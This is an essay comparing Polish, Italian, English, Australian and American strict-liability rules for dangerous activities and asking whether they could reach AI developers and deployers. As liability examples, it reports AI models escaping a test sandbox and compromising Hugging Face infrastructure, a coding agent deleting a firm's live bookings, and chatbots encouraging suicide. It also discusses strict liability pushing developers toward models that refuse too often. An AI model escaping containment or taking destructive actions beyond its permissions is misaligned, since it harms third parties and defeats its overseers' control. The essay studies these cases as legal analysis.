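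The wide reading of "movement" makes the software argument riskier than it appears in Michalak's version. Article 435 classifies whole enterprises and then covers nearly everything they do. If a court brought a model developer under the article because some hospitals use its model to plan radiation doses, the developer would also be strictly liable for a bad recipe from the same model and for a visitor's fall in its lobby. Limiting the rule to high-risk businesses does not prevent this, because one general-purpose model has both risky and harmless uses. The limit would work only together with Moska's narrower reading, under which the particular activity that caused the harm must be dangerous.

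### A power station, a data centre and a chatbot company

The simplest case is a power station that uses an AI system to run its control room. Article 435 applies whether people or software set the controls. If the system overloads a boiler and the explosion injures people living nearby, the operator must pay unless he can prove one of the three defences. He can avoid liability by blaming the developer only if the developer was solely at fault, which would be hard to show because the explosion also resulted from the station's own operation. He could try to recover the money from a careless developer afterwards. Moska's narrower reading would lead to the same result, because an exploding boiler is the danger the rule was made for.

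A data centre, the building full of servers on which AI models run, is harder to classify. It easily passes Lewaszkiewicz-Petrykowska's test because it uses a great deal of electricity, uses it directly, and could not exist without it. The result under the 1977 factors is less certain. The servers themselves are not very dangerous, although the large batteries and fuel tanks that many centres keep for power cuts can burn. Converting electricity into computation is complicated, but a court might doubt that it is "work" in the sense the judges meant in 1977. If a battery fire spread to the neighbouring building, a claim under Article 435 would be quite plausible.

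The claim would be much weaker if the harm came from an answer given by a model that a customer was running on the servers. The data-centre operator does not decide the model's purpose or its answers. A court could place the answer within the movement of the customer's business and treat the data centre merely as its supplier of computing power. It could also find that a wrong medical answer is not a normal consequence of running servers, just as a power company would not be held liable for what its customers print.

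An online chatbot company usually rents its computing power from another company's data centre, and that company carries out the complicated conversion of energy. The chatbot company's own equipment is not dangerous, and it depends on electricity about as much as a law firm does. It therefore fails the first element, the type of enterprise, for the same reasons as the cinema. The rule could cover it only if software itself counted as a natural force.

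The result changes if an old industrial company uses the same chatbot. Suppose a railway's chatbot tells a passenger on crutches that the lift at his station is working. The lift is out of order, and he falls on the stairs. The railway is an enterprise set in motion by natural forces, and answering passengers' questions is part of its business, so on the wide reading it is strictly liable. If the chatbot had belonged to an online travel agency, he would have to prove that the agency was at fault. The same difference in liability exists between the railway and the cinema in Moska's survey, and the respondents saw no reason to treat those two differently.

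### Why energy does not measure informational harm

Lawmakers wrote the railway acts for accidents in which the energy itself did the damage. A heavier or faster train hits harder, and a boiler under more pressure throws its fragments further when it bursts. The amount of energy in the equipment was therefore a rough but sensible indication of how severe an accident could be, and courts that look for large elementary powers still rely on this connection.

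The connection does not hold when a system causes harm through the information it gives. A chatbot uses about the same electricity to give a patient the right dose of a medicine as to give a dose ten times too high. The harm depends on whether the patient believes the answer, whether a pharmacist checks it and how strong the medicine is. A small model on a phone can give a fatal answer, while a model that takes a whole data centre to train may be used for harmless tasks such as writing poems. The energy for training is also used before the first user asks a question, and a mistake that training leaves in the model can then harm any number of people with very little extra energy. Moska's proposed criteria, the size and probability of the damage, suit this kind of harm much better than energy use does.

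According to Lerman-Balsaux and colleagues, Polish law does not compensate pure economic loss, which is often the only harm that wrong information causes. Even if a court accepted software as a natural force, an investor who followed a chatbot's bad advice would therefore gain nothing from Article 435, but a patient physically injured by taking the wrong dose could benefit from it.

If Article 435 does not apply, the patient usually has to prove fault, which is difficult, or rely on the law on defective products. According to Lerman-Balsaux and colleagues, Bosek would hold a person liable for a robot that changes its own algorithm only if that person knew or should have known of the resulting danger and had a duty to prevent it. He considers constant supervision of an autonomous robot impossible, and most users have neither the source code nor the expertise to check it. A chatbot company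 that had tested its product properly could therefore avoid liability for fault, while a power station operator that had tested its control system just as carefully would still have to pay for the explosion.

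## Italy and other codes with a general rule on dangerous activities

Under Article 2050 of the Italian Civil Code of 1942, anyone who harms another person while carrying on an activity that is dangerous by its nature, or because of the means used, must pay compensation unless he proves that he took all suitable measures to avoid the harm. This is a general clause, which describes a kind of danger and does not list particular technologies, so what powers a business does not matter. A claimant who wants to apply it to software must show that the activity is dangerous, but does not have to treat software as a natural force, the approach Michalak suggested in Poland.

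The drafters described the rule as the real innovation among the code's provisions on wrongs. According to Riccio's *Responsabilità da esercizio di attività pericolose* (2025), neither the French nor the German code had anything similar. The drafters took the idea from a road traffic act of 1933 and widened it to every activity that can endanger others. People injured by industry often could not find out who had made the mistake, so the code shifted the burden of proof to the operator. The drafters stopped short of full strict liability because Italy was still largely agricultural and they feared it would discourage useful businesses.

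### The operator's defence

The victim has to prove the harm and show that the activity caused it. Italian scholars have long disagreed about the basis of the operator's liability. Some see a presumption of fault, because the operator can escape liability by showing how carefully he acted. Most see strict liability, because the operator also pays when the cause was a defective tool or a safety measure that failed.

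In practice the courts come close to strict liability. The Supreme Court (Corte di Cassazione) held in 2023 that operators must show that they used every care or measure that could prevent the harm. Showing that they broke no law and no rule of ordinary prudence is not enough. The state of the art sets the standard, and a lack of money is no excuse. Carelessness by the victim or a third party helps the operator only if it rules out the activity as a cause with certainty. In a 2022 case, a crate of glass tipped over at a glassworks. The victim was partly to blame, but the owner was still liable because he had not shown that the crate was resting on its proper stand.

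### How an unlisted activity becomes dangerous

At first the courts mostly applied Article 2050 to activities that needed a licence under the public security act of 1931, such as making explosives, using toxic gases and storing mineral oil. In 1955 the Supreme Court held that the article also covers activities that are dangerous in themselves or because of the equipment used. Under the usual statistical test, which Riccio takes from the civil lawyer Pier Giuseppe Monateri, an activity is dangerous if it causes many accidents or threatens to cause very serious ones.

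Courts have since applied the article to motorcycle and bobsleigh races, a rally of off-road vehicles and the sale of tobacco. The 2009 tobacco ruling relied on the fact that the product's only use is smoking, which harms people. The courts have refused to apply the article to running a ski facility and to an amusement park's miniature train, which everyone nearby could see moving. In the ski case, the Supreme Court distinguished dangerous activities from normally harmless ones that become dangerous because of how someone carries them out. The second kind falls under Article 2043, the ordinary rule on fault.

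In a 2004 ruling, the court held that the danger of an activity can lie in the things it produces, such as gas cylinders or bullets, and can last after they leave the producer. The producer can therefore be liable for harm that happens later.

Whether an activity counts as dangerous can change with technology. Riccio points out that better safety can make an activity harmless, and that courts have often applied the article to new activities that were dangerous because people poorly understood the equipment. This flexibility is an advantage over the German list. An Italian judge could have awarded compensation to the flooded timber importer without waiting for the legislature, if the evidence showed that high-pressure water mains were dangerous. But a business may learn only from a judgment that its past activity counted as dangerous.

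### Personal data: the closest precedent for software

The activities that Riccio lists as dangerous all threatened people's bodies or property, except the processing of personal data. A 1996 act brought data processing under Article 2050, and Article 15 of the 2003 data protection code kept it there until the legislature repealed Article 15 in 2018. As the Corte di Cassazione (2014) quoted Article 15, anyone who harmed others through the processing of personal data had to pay compensation under Article 2050.

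According to Cucumile (2018), in *La tutela comunitaria ed italiana della privacy*, claimants had to prove the harm and that the processing caused it, and defendants had to prove that they had taken all suitable measures. Claimants did not have to prove that the processing was dangerous, which is the hardest step in a claim about software today.

*Trattamento dei dati personali come attività pericolosa* (2014) is a Supreme Court ruling printed in a law journal. A regional authority had disclosed, and a bank had recorded, a reference to a 1992 law that compensates people harmed by compulsory vaccination or infected with HIV through blood products. The reference therefore revealed something about the health of the person concerned. The court held that the authority and the bank should have used encryption or code numbers, as the data protection code required for health data. It treated encryption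 as a minimum measure and sent the case back to a court in Naples to decide on compensation.

The Supreme Court also limited compensation for non-financial damage such as distress. In a July 2014 ruling, which Ducato discusses in *La lesione della privacy di fronte alla "soglia di risarcibilità"*, it allowed such compensation only where there was both a grave infringement and serious harm.

Some customers used the same rule against banks after online fraud. In a case before the Giudice di Pace di Ottaviano (2011), a local court near Naples, a branch manager had blocked an attempted transfer of €6,750.31 because the customer had reported an earlier fraud. The judge concluded that the bank could have prevented the earlier loss too if it had monitored the online connection from the start, and applied Article 15 and Article 2050. This reasoning relies heavily on hindsight, and once a measure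 has worked, it is hard for the defendant to argue that it was not suitable the first time.

In another case, summarised by the law firm Consulenza Legale Italia, the appeal court also applied Article 2050 to online fraud against customers of the postal company Poste Italiane. But it assumed, without evidence, that the customers had given their details away in reply to an email. The Supreme Court rejected that assumption, because Poste Italiane had to prove that the customers had ordered the payment.

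Later rulings allocate the burden of proof in much the same way, but through contract law and the rules on payment services. In Corte di Cassazione (2019), a customer had lost €59,800 from her postal account through withdrawals that she said were not hers. The court confirmed that the theft of codes is a business risk, which the provider must guard against by checking that the customer ordered the transaction. She still lost the case, partly because she had waited more than two years to report the withdrawals. In Corte di Cassazione (2024), the court described the provider's liability as contractual and excluded it only where the customer was grossly negligent. A person who has a contract with an AI company may likewise find contract law more useful than Article 2050. Article 2050 matters most to those without such a contract, such as the car-rental firms.

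The data rule is a limited precedent for applying Article 2050 to AI. Cucumile reports two readings of Article 15. On one, the legislature declared all data processing dangerous. On the other, it only borrowed Article 2050's burden of proof, since nobody could seriously regard every customer list as dangerous. The history supports the second reading. The EU's 1995 data protection directive let defendants escape liability by proving that they were not responsible for the harm, and Riccio explains that the Italian legislature chose Article 2050 because its defence fitted that requirement. The precedent therefore shows that Article 2050 can handle harm done through information, but not that a judge would find software dangerous without a statute.

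Claims about personal data now fall under Article 82 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It makes those who control the processing liable for harm from processing that breaches the regulation, unless they prove they were in no way responsible. Riccio expects the older Italian rulings to continue to influence judges.

### General clauses in other codes

Moska lists ten European codes and statutes with a clause on especially dangerous activities or sources of danger, including Article 1079 of the Russian code and section 2925 of the Czech code of 2012. The usual argument for such clauses is that new technologies now reach mass production too quickly for lawmakers to write a separate rule for each one.

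Some clauses cover dangerous things as well as activities, or things alone. Article 1970 of the Peruvian Civil Code makes anyone who causes harm through a risky or dangerous good or activity liable. The article does not require the danger to be physical. Peruvian scholars have argued over whether a good can be dangerous in itself, as a pistol or a car might be, or only through its use. A reform group's 2019 draft removed the reference to goods because the group considered only the activity or its result dangerous. The draft also adds a defence of suitable measures, which Riccio considers less strict than the Italian one.

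Argentina's old civil code referred only to dangerous things. Under that wording, a person harmed by a program would first have to persuade the court that the program was a thing, an argument much like the one over whether electric current is a thing.

### Italian scholars on AI

Italy has no liability rules specific to AI (Association Henri Capitant, 2025), and its general AI law of September 2025 did not create a special liability regime. In *Criteri di rischio e regole di responsabilità nell'utilizzo dell'intelligenza artificiale*, Bonamini (2026) proposes Article 2050 as the central rule for high-risk AI and Article 2043 for the rest. He takes the dividing line from the EU's AI Act, which classes certain uses as high-risk and defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. None of the Italian and foreign AI rulings he discusses rests on Article 2050, so no court has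 yet tested the proposal.

Bonamini cites several scholars who agree with him, including Mario Barcellona, who would apply strict liability under Article 2050 to all the specific risks of using AI. Barcellona relies on four features of AI: the system works in a standardised way, people largely lack control over it, its outputs are immediate and irreversible, and it can keep changing as it learns. These features explain why accidents are hard to prevent, but we can learn little from them about how bad the accidents are. For example, a program that recommends songs may have most of these features but poses little danger.

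Antonio Albanese, another Italian scholar, would use Article 2050 only where the activity is risky even without AI. If a fireworks factory uses AI to mix its powder, the article applies because of the powder. Elsewhere, he argues, a provider that ignores the AI Act's risk-management duties is at fault as an organisation, so Article 2043 is enough. His solution fits existing rulings more easily, but a victim gets nothing if the provider did everything the AI Act requires.

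Riccio warns against extending the article to AI while the market is still developing. He argues that only the richest companies could afford the liability, that Europe would fall further behind the United States, and that businesses have less reason to invest in safety if they are liable whatever precautions they take. The concern about small companies is plausible, although insurance could reduce it. The argument about safety is weaker, because a company that pays for every accident still saves money by preventing those that would cost more than the precautions.

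Some disagreement is about how to draft the rules. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for its legal affairs committee, recommends one strict regime for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator, to keep national laws from diverging. Bertolini (2025), in *¡La inteligencia artificial no existe!*, disputes that liability rules for advanced technologies should be technology-neutral. A song recommender and a surgical robot have little in common beyond being called AI, so a rule for "AI" may be too broad for the same reason that a general clause is vague.

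### A system whose danger depends on its use

A court applying Article 2050 to a general-purpose system would first have to decide which activity it is judging. Training and selling a model is a different activity from using it to answer patients' questions about medicines. The service for patients may well count as dangerous under the statistical test, because a wrong dose can kill. The model as a whole is harder to classify, because most of its answers are harmless but the rare harmful ones may add up to many accidents across millions of users.

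The existing rulings mostly favour the developer. Tobacco production counted as a dangerous activity because tobacco has a single, harmful use, but a general-purpose model has many uses. The developer could cite the ski ruling to argue that a harmless product became dangerous through someone else's conduct. The claimant's best answer is the gas cylinder ruling, which held that a product can remain dangerous after it leaves the maker. But a leaking cylinder is dangerous wherever it is used, while a model's tendency to invent drug doses doesn't harm people who use it for unrelated tasks.

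The AI Act leads to a similar division. A business that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If courts followed Bonamini, liability under Article 2050 would therefore fall mainly on the company that chose the risky use. The article would probably not cover PocketOS's agent, because managing car-rental bookings is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The rental firms could still argue that an agent able to delete live data is a dangerous means, but they would need accident figures to support this.

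Financial loss would be less of an obstacle in Italy than in Poland. Italian law requires "unjust" harm, and since a 1971 Supreme Court ruling this has included harm to contractual rights. The rental firms could argue that the deletion deprived them of the service PocketOS owed them.

### Suitable measures for unknown uses

A fireworks maker can list the ways fireworks injure people and take precautions against each, but the maker of a general-purpose model cannot do the same for its product. If a court judged each accident with hindsight, as the judge in Ottaviano did, it would nearly always find a measure that would have worked, such as having the model refuse the question or ask for confirmation before deleting anything. The defence would then almost never succeed.

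The civil lawyer Pietro Trimarchi, whom Bonamini cites, offers a more workable reading. He holds that the operator must adopt the safety measures that existing technology offers for its chosen kind of production, but does not have to give up that production. For a model developer, this would mean measures that do not depend on knowing how the model will be used, such as testing before release, monitoring afterwards, limits on irreversible actions and clear information for deployers. The AI Act already requires risk management, monitoring and information for high-risk systems. As with encryption in 2014, a court could treat compliance with these duties as a minimum that does not by itself prove that the operator took every suitable measure.

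The deployer knows how the system will be used, so its task is clearer. A company that runs a coding agent on live bookings can keep powerful tokens out of the agent's reach and store backups elsewhere. If a court considered the PocketOS agent dangerous, the companies behind it would have a weak defence, because requiring confirmation before a deletion was a cheap and well-known precaution. Blaming PocketOS for the token in the unrelated file would not help them much, since a third party's mistake is a defence only if it rules out the agent's part in the accident.

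The article helps the victim less with causation. The logs showed that the agent had sent the deletion command, but a patient who took ten times the right dose would have to prove that the chatbot's answer was the reason. If doubt about causation can't be resolved, the victim loses in Italy, whereas in Austria the operator of a dangerous business does. The withdrawn EU directive would have let courts order providers of high-risk AI to disclose relevant evidence, which might have helped such a patient at least find out what the system had told him.

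## Abnormally dangerous activities in common law

The common-law rule of strict liability for dangerous activities comes from one English case about a flooded coal mine. Like Article 2050 in Italy, the modern American version can cover activities that nobody had thought of when the rule was developed. But an American defendant cannot avoid liability by proving that he took every suitable measure to prevent harm, which may be why judges apply the rule to very few activities.

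### A reservoir, a mine and the elements of the rule

John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found disused mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled in December 1860, the water broke through the shafts and flooded a nearby mine that Thomas Fletcher worked. Rylands had not been careless himself, and the law did not make him liable for his independent contractors' negligence. Fletcher still won, and in 1868 the House of Lords, then the highest English court, upheld the judgment in *Rylands v Fletcher*.

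Mr Justice Blackburn, whose opinion the Lords approved, drew a general rule from older cases about cattle that strayed into a neighbour's corn and filth that seeped from a privy into a neighbour's cellar. Under that rule, whoever brings onto his land, for his own purposes, something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril". Lord Cairns added that the use of the land must be "non-natural". A claimant therefore has to show that the defendant collected something on his land that was likely to do harm if it escaped, that keeping it there was a non-natural use, and that it escaped and caused the damage. The defendant can still rely on an act of God or the claimant's own fault.

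English judges have since narrowed this rule. In *Read v Lyons*, an inspector hurt by an explosion inside a munitions factory lost her case because nothing had escaped from the premises. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), water leaking from a pipe that supplied a block of flats washed away the embankment under a gas main. The House of Lords refused strict liability because supplying water to homes is an ordinary use of land. It also confirmed that the rule protects interests in land, so it does not cover bodily injury.

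In July 2026 OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from other systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), they compromised parts of the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The first elements of *Rylands* fit quite well, since OpenAI kept something for its own purposes that was likely to do mischief if it got out. The later elements do not fit, because the models sent commands over a network, nothing physical crossed a boundary between two pieces of land, and Hugging Face's loss had nothing to do with the use of its land.

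### Australia's return to negligence

The High Court of Australia absorbed the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* into negligence in 1994, in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones*. Contractors welding in the authority's building set fire to insulation material, and the fire destroyed frozen vegetables that General Jones stored there. The majority found that nobody could say with confidence what counted as a dangerous thing or a non-natural use. They also reasoned that negligence already requires more care as the danger grows, so the two rules lead to nearly the same result for very dangerous activities.

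The court kept the part of the old rule that had mattered most to Fletcher. A person who brings a dangerous substance or activity onto premises he controls is liable if his contractors are careless, however carefully he chose them, so the port authority had to pay. If an Australian hospital hires an outside firm to install an AI system that regulates its oxygen supply, the hospital could be liable for the firm's careless work, but not for an accident that nobody could have prevented by taking care. Under Australian law, the victim of such an accident now bears the loss unless a statute provides otherwise.

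### The American tests

American law went the other way and turned *Rylands* into a category that does not depend on land. The main texts are the Restatements, summaries of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. They do not bind courts, but courts often adopt them. The first Restatement, in the 1930s, spoke of "ultrahazardous" activities. The Second, whose section 520 dates from 1977, changed the term to "abnormally dangerous" and listed six factors:

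1. a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or movable property;
2. the likelihood that the harm will be great;
3. the inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care;
4. the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage;
5. the inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it happens;
6. the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The judge weighs the factors together, and no single one has to be present. The liability covers only the kind of harm whose risk makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a lorry full of dynamite runs over a pedestrian without exploding, the pedestrian has to prove negligence.

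Section 20 of the Third Restatement, published in 2010, replaced the Second Restatement's balancing of factors with two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when all actors use reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage. A court applying it therefore cannot call a common activity abnormally dangerous because the other factors are strong, as it could under the Second Restatement.

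### Why courts rarely apply the rule

*Indiana Harbor Belt v American Cyanamid* (1990) is the best-known example of judicial restraint. In January 1979 a railway tank car carrying 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, began to leak in a switching yard near Chicago. The authorities evacuated the neighbourhood, and the clean-up cost the switching company nearly a million dollars. The company sued the chemical's manufacturer, which had shipped the car. The trial judge held the manufacturer strictly liable, but a federal appeals court reversed.

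Judge Richard Posner, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that acrylonitrile does not eat through steel, so the car leaked because somebody had failed to maintain or inspect it. Ordinary care would have prevented the accident, so negligence law could deal with it. He then considered whether strict liability would lead shippers to change the activity itself, for example by sending the chemical around cities. Since the railway network runs through cities, the detours would have been long and possibly more dangerous. He concluded that abnormal danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities". Otherwise every maker of a hazardous chemical would be strictly liable for whatever other people did with it.

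Blasting is the standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity, because even an expert cannot fully control where the debris lands. Nuclear waste is another example. Most other activities don't qualify, because care would remove nearly all the risk or because they are common. Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. The comments to section 20 give guns as an example and attribute the danger to improper use, not the sale.

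Under Posner's distinction, a claimant cannot simply call an AI model dangerous, because the model is more like the chemical than the shipment. As under Article 2050, the claimant has to identify an activity, such as training the model or giving it control of a factory, and show that the activity remains very risky even when done carefully.

### The case for covering AI

Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that some uses of AI already pass the six-factor test. Her main example is a widely used tool for selecting patients for extra care, which favoured White patients over Black patients. She accepts that the test fits AI badly and proposes dropping the factors on common usage and location. She would also adapt the requirement that care cannot remove the risk, because the makers of AI systems do not know precisely how the systems reach their results. Her proposal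 covers only injuries to people, land and movable property.

The hospital tool is a weak example for her purpose. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that one such tool used past spending on a patient as a stand-in for medical need, and that a better measure cut the bias by 84 per cent. This defect looks like the leaking tank car because a developer can find it by testing and mostly remove it by choosing different data. It is therefore a reason to hold a careless developer liable for negligence.

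Henson's comparison with nuclear power is more useful. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires each nuclear plant operator to buy insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all licensed operators contribute to a second layer of coverage, up to a fixed amount. After a sufficiently serious accident, operators give up their defences, and victims have to prove only their loss and its cause. In exchange, the act caps the operators' liability. Henson would use the same arrangement for AI, so that victims are paid and the industry can survive a disaster.

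In 2024, Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on AI governance, applied section 20 to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. In his view, training and deploying such models is clearly not in common usage, because hardly anyone has the enormous computing resources required. The main issue is therefore whether a highly significant risk remains after reasonable care. Weil thinks it does, because developers may be unable to prevent a model from pursuing goals nobody intended or from helping someone cause a catastrophe.

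He concedes that courts would probably not reach this result by applying existing doctrine mechanically, because they have never treated a software project as abnormally dangerous. But he thinks the extension fits the reason for the category, and says courts should make it if they are persuaded that these systems carry a significant risk of human extinction. A judge who doubts the evidence about how dangerous the models are would have no reason to extend the category.

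Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, relies on the Hugging Face breach to argue that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. He says strict liability would spare judges and juries from working out what careful AI research looks like, and would make companies pay for accidents whose costs now fall on others. He would let victims claim the whole loss from either the company hosting the model or the person using it. He admits that such claims would face a serious obstacle, since the American rule developed around physical injury and property damage, not stolen data or lost money.

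A defendant, or a judge in Posner's tradition, could easily answer him from his own account of the breach. OpenAI had tested an advanced model with few safeguards and did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. If better safeguards and closer monitoring would have stopped the models, the breach is evidence of negligence. It shows that the risk remains despite reasonable care only if a careful company would have suffered the breach too.

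### The case for negligence

In a 2024 RAND primer on liability for large-scale AI damage, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that existing US tort law exposes developers to considerable liability, especially those that neglect rigorous safety procedures. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan compares negligence with strict liability point by point and favours negligence, with some changes to make it easier for victims to use.

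#### Misuse by others

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. A general strict liability rule would make the developer liable, because the theft would not have happened without the model. He thinks virtually no court would accept this. He reaches the same conclusion about a university that takes over a model, adapts it carelessly for diagnosing rare diseases and harms a patient. In that case the university should be liable, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness.

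His deeper objection concerns benefits that the developer cannot charge for. Suppose a developer is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. The answers may help thousands of people avoid an overdose, but the developer earns little from that. If it must pay whenever somebody uses an answer for self-harm, its cheapest policy is to have the model refuse too often. Under negligence, it pays only when giving the information was unjustified. Weil and the economist Steven Shavell reply that governments should subsidise activities with wide benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy does not change the developer's incentive in each particular conversation.

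This objection is strong for ordinary questions and answers, but much weaker for the largest risks. Strict liability could be limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw this line. An AI that can attack a power grid on its own is more dangerous than one that finds mistakes in simple code, but one that finds mistakes in complicated code falls somewhere in between. He thinks a judge would have to classify it by weighing risks and reasons, as negligence law already does. But judges also have to distinguish blasting from ordinary digging, and they do so once for the whole activity, whereas negligence requires a new weighing for every defendant and every release.

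#### Proof of breach

Carelessness is hard to prove with learned systems, because only the developer holds the training data, test results and internal emails. Ramakrishnan would solve this problem within negligence law. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, he would let a jury infer carelessness from that behaviour alone, much as it may when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove it had been careful, which would bring the law close to the Italian rule.

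He adds that strict liability would give claimants less reason to search company files, although such searches have helped to expose dangerous products in other industries. The argument has limited force because, as he notes, claimants still look for evidence of wrongdoing to raise damages. His comparison is also uneven, because it sets negligence law with the relaxed proof he proposes, which victims cannot yet rely on, against strict liability as it stands.

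#### Mass harm and insolvency

A company cannot pay more than it owns, which weakens strict liability for very large accidents. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The basic one cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%, and the other two cut it further but cost more. The first three columns below contain his figures, and the rest follow from them by multiplication, assuming the company cares only about expected cost.

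| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to others | Company's total cost if liable | Company's total cost if not liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,000m | $60m | $10m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,000m | $75m | $50m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $205m | $200m |

Under strict liability, the company is liable whichever programme it chooses, but it can lose at most its $5 billion. It therefore picks the basic programme, which costs it $60 million in all, although the comprehensive one would be far better for everybody else. Under negligence, if the courts regard the advanced programme as careful enough, the company pays $50 million for that programme and avoids liability, which is cheaper than choosing the basic programme and being liable. In this case, Ramakrishnan is right that negligence leads to more safety.

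But if the courts demand the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million, the company goes back to the basic one, which has an expected total cost of $60 million. So in his example negligence helps only while the required precautions are fairly cheap compared with what the company could lose, and neither rule produces the best result.

According to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Henson's insurance pool would help with smaller disasters, but only a handful of frontier developers could share the cost. Weil's main answer is to let courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, in smaller accidents that came close to something much worse. The company would then pay for part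 of the larger risk while it still has the money.

#### Activity levels

Wagner's point about how many trains a railway runs is also the usual economic argument for strict liability. Ramakrishnan illustrates it with a careful lorry driver who takes a long route to the shop for the view and would do so less often if he had to pay for every accident.

In a manuscript of July 2026, Weil applied this to frontier AI. He argues that negligence concerns the precautions a developer could have added, so it does not cover harm from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be careless. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a medicine it knows to be too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no AI company that had defended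 a suit by calling its model's behaviour impossible to predict or prevent. Instead, the companies say they took reasonable precautions.

Ramakrishnan's answer is convincing as a description of American law. A jury is unlikely to excuse a company for releasing a model that it knew it could not control. But Weil's point still holds where the release was justified. If a model saves many lives and kills a few people in ways nobody could prevent, releasing it may be reasonable, and under negligence the victims' families receive nothing. The Prussian lawmakers made railways liable even without negligence, although railways also brought benefits that their owners could not charge for.

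Ramakrishnan thinks neither kind of liability is enough. A company that tests for dangers also creates evidence against itself, so the risk of lawsuits may discourage testing. He therefore calls for regulation before release.

### Three systems under section 20

The first condition is that the activity creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. When a customer-service chatbot answers questions about refunds, its mistakes usually cost people money, which is not physical harm. Some could lead to an injury, as when the railway's chatbot wrongly told the passenger on crutches that the lift was working. But that risk is small, and the railway could nearly remove it by connecting the chatbot to the lift's fault reports.

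Chatbots that hold long, intimate conversations are more dangerous, and several families have sued over suicides. But their own allegations make it hard to show that the danger remains even when the developer takes reasonable care. For example, Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI rushed the release of the chatbot he used, over the objections of safety researchers. If proper testing would have saved him, the danger was one that reasonable care could have prevented.

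An autonomous coding agent also fails the first condition in most present uses. The Third Restatement defines physical harm as impairment of the human body, land or tangible property, and the deleted rental bookings are none of these unless a court treats a wiped disk as damaged. The risk must also remain when "all actors" take reasonable care. Those actors include PocketOS, which left a powerful token in a file, and Railway, which kept backups on the same volume as the live data. If all the companies had been careful, the deletion would very probably not have happened.

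The result could differ for an agent that controls physical equipment. If an agent managed a chemical plant and sometimes opened the wrong valve for reasons that no test revealed, the harm would be physical, and care would not have prevented it. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is adequate if careful use of agents still leaves a risk to outsiders. A claimant would need figures on how often such failures happen in well-run plants.

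The training of a frontier model is the hardest case. Harm does not have to be probable, because even a small chance of an enormous disaster can be a highly significant risk. The developers' own statements would help a claimant, because a company that has published warnings about a danger could hardly call it unforeseeable. The Platkin complaint quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. It also quotes a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

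A large part of the danger from AI models comes from people who would use them to build weapons or attack computer systems. Someone who does this is not using reasonable care, so a court could leave out this risk when deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, as the comments to section 20 do with the improper use of guns. The remaining danger is that a model causes serious physical harm by itself even though its developer and users were careful. The evidence for this is mostly experiments, expert forecasts and incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, in which no one was hurt.

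Even if a court accepted that training an AI model is abnormally dangerous because it risks catastrophe, strict liability would cover only catastrophic harm of that kind. A patient who took the wrong dose on the model's advice would still have to prove negligence, as would a pedestrian run over by a lorry carrying dynamite. And after a catastrophe, the developer could probably pay for only a small part of the damage.

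### Common usage and the growth of AI

The second condition excludes activities in common usage, such as driving. The comments to section 20 explain the exclusion partly by fairness. When most people drive, they impose roughly equal risks on one another, and nearly everyone benefits. An activity can also be in common usage when only one company carries it on. The comments give the example of electric wires and gas mains, which reach almost every home even though a single firm may run them.

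Using a chatbot is a matter of common usage. In a Pew Research Center survey in early 2025, 34 per cent of US adults said they had used ChatGPT, and that October OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users worldwide. Use has grown since. A customer-service chatbot would therefore fail the second condition as well as the first. Coding agents are less familiar to the general public, but they are ordinary tools in the software trade. Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, found in 2025 that 84 per cent of the developers it surveyed used AI tools or planned to.

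Whether training frontier models counts as common usage depends on how a court describes the activity. Only a few companies train them, which supports Weil's argument. If the activity also includes offering the finished model to the public, the comparison with electric wires becomes a serious problem for him, because one company's model may reach hundreds of millions of people. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers, some of them outside the United States, which would weaken Weil's argument even if the activity covers only training.

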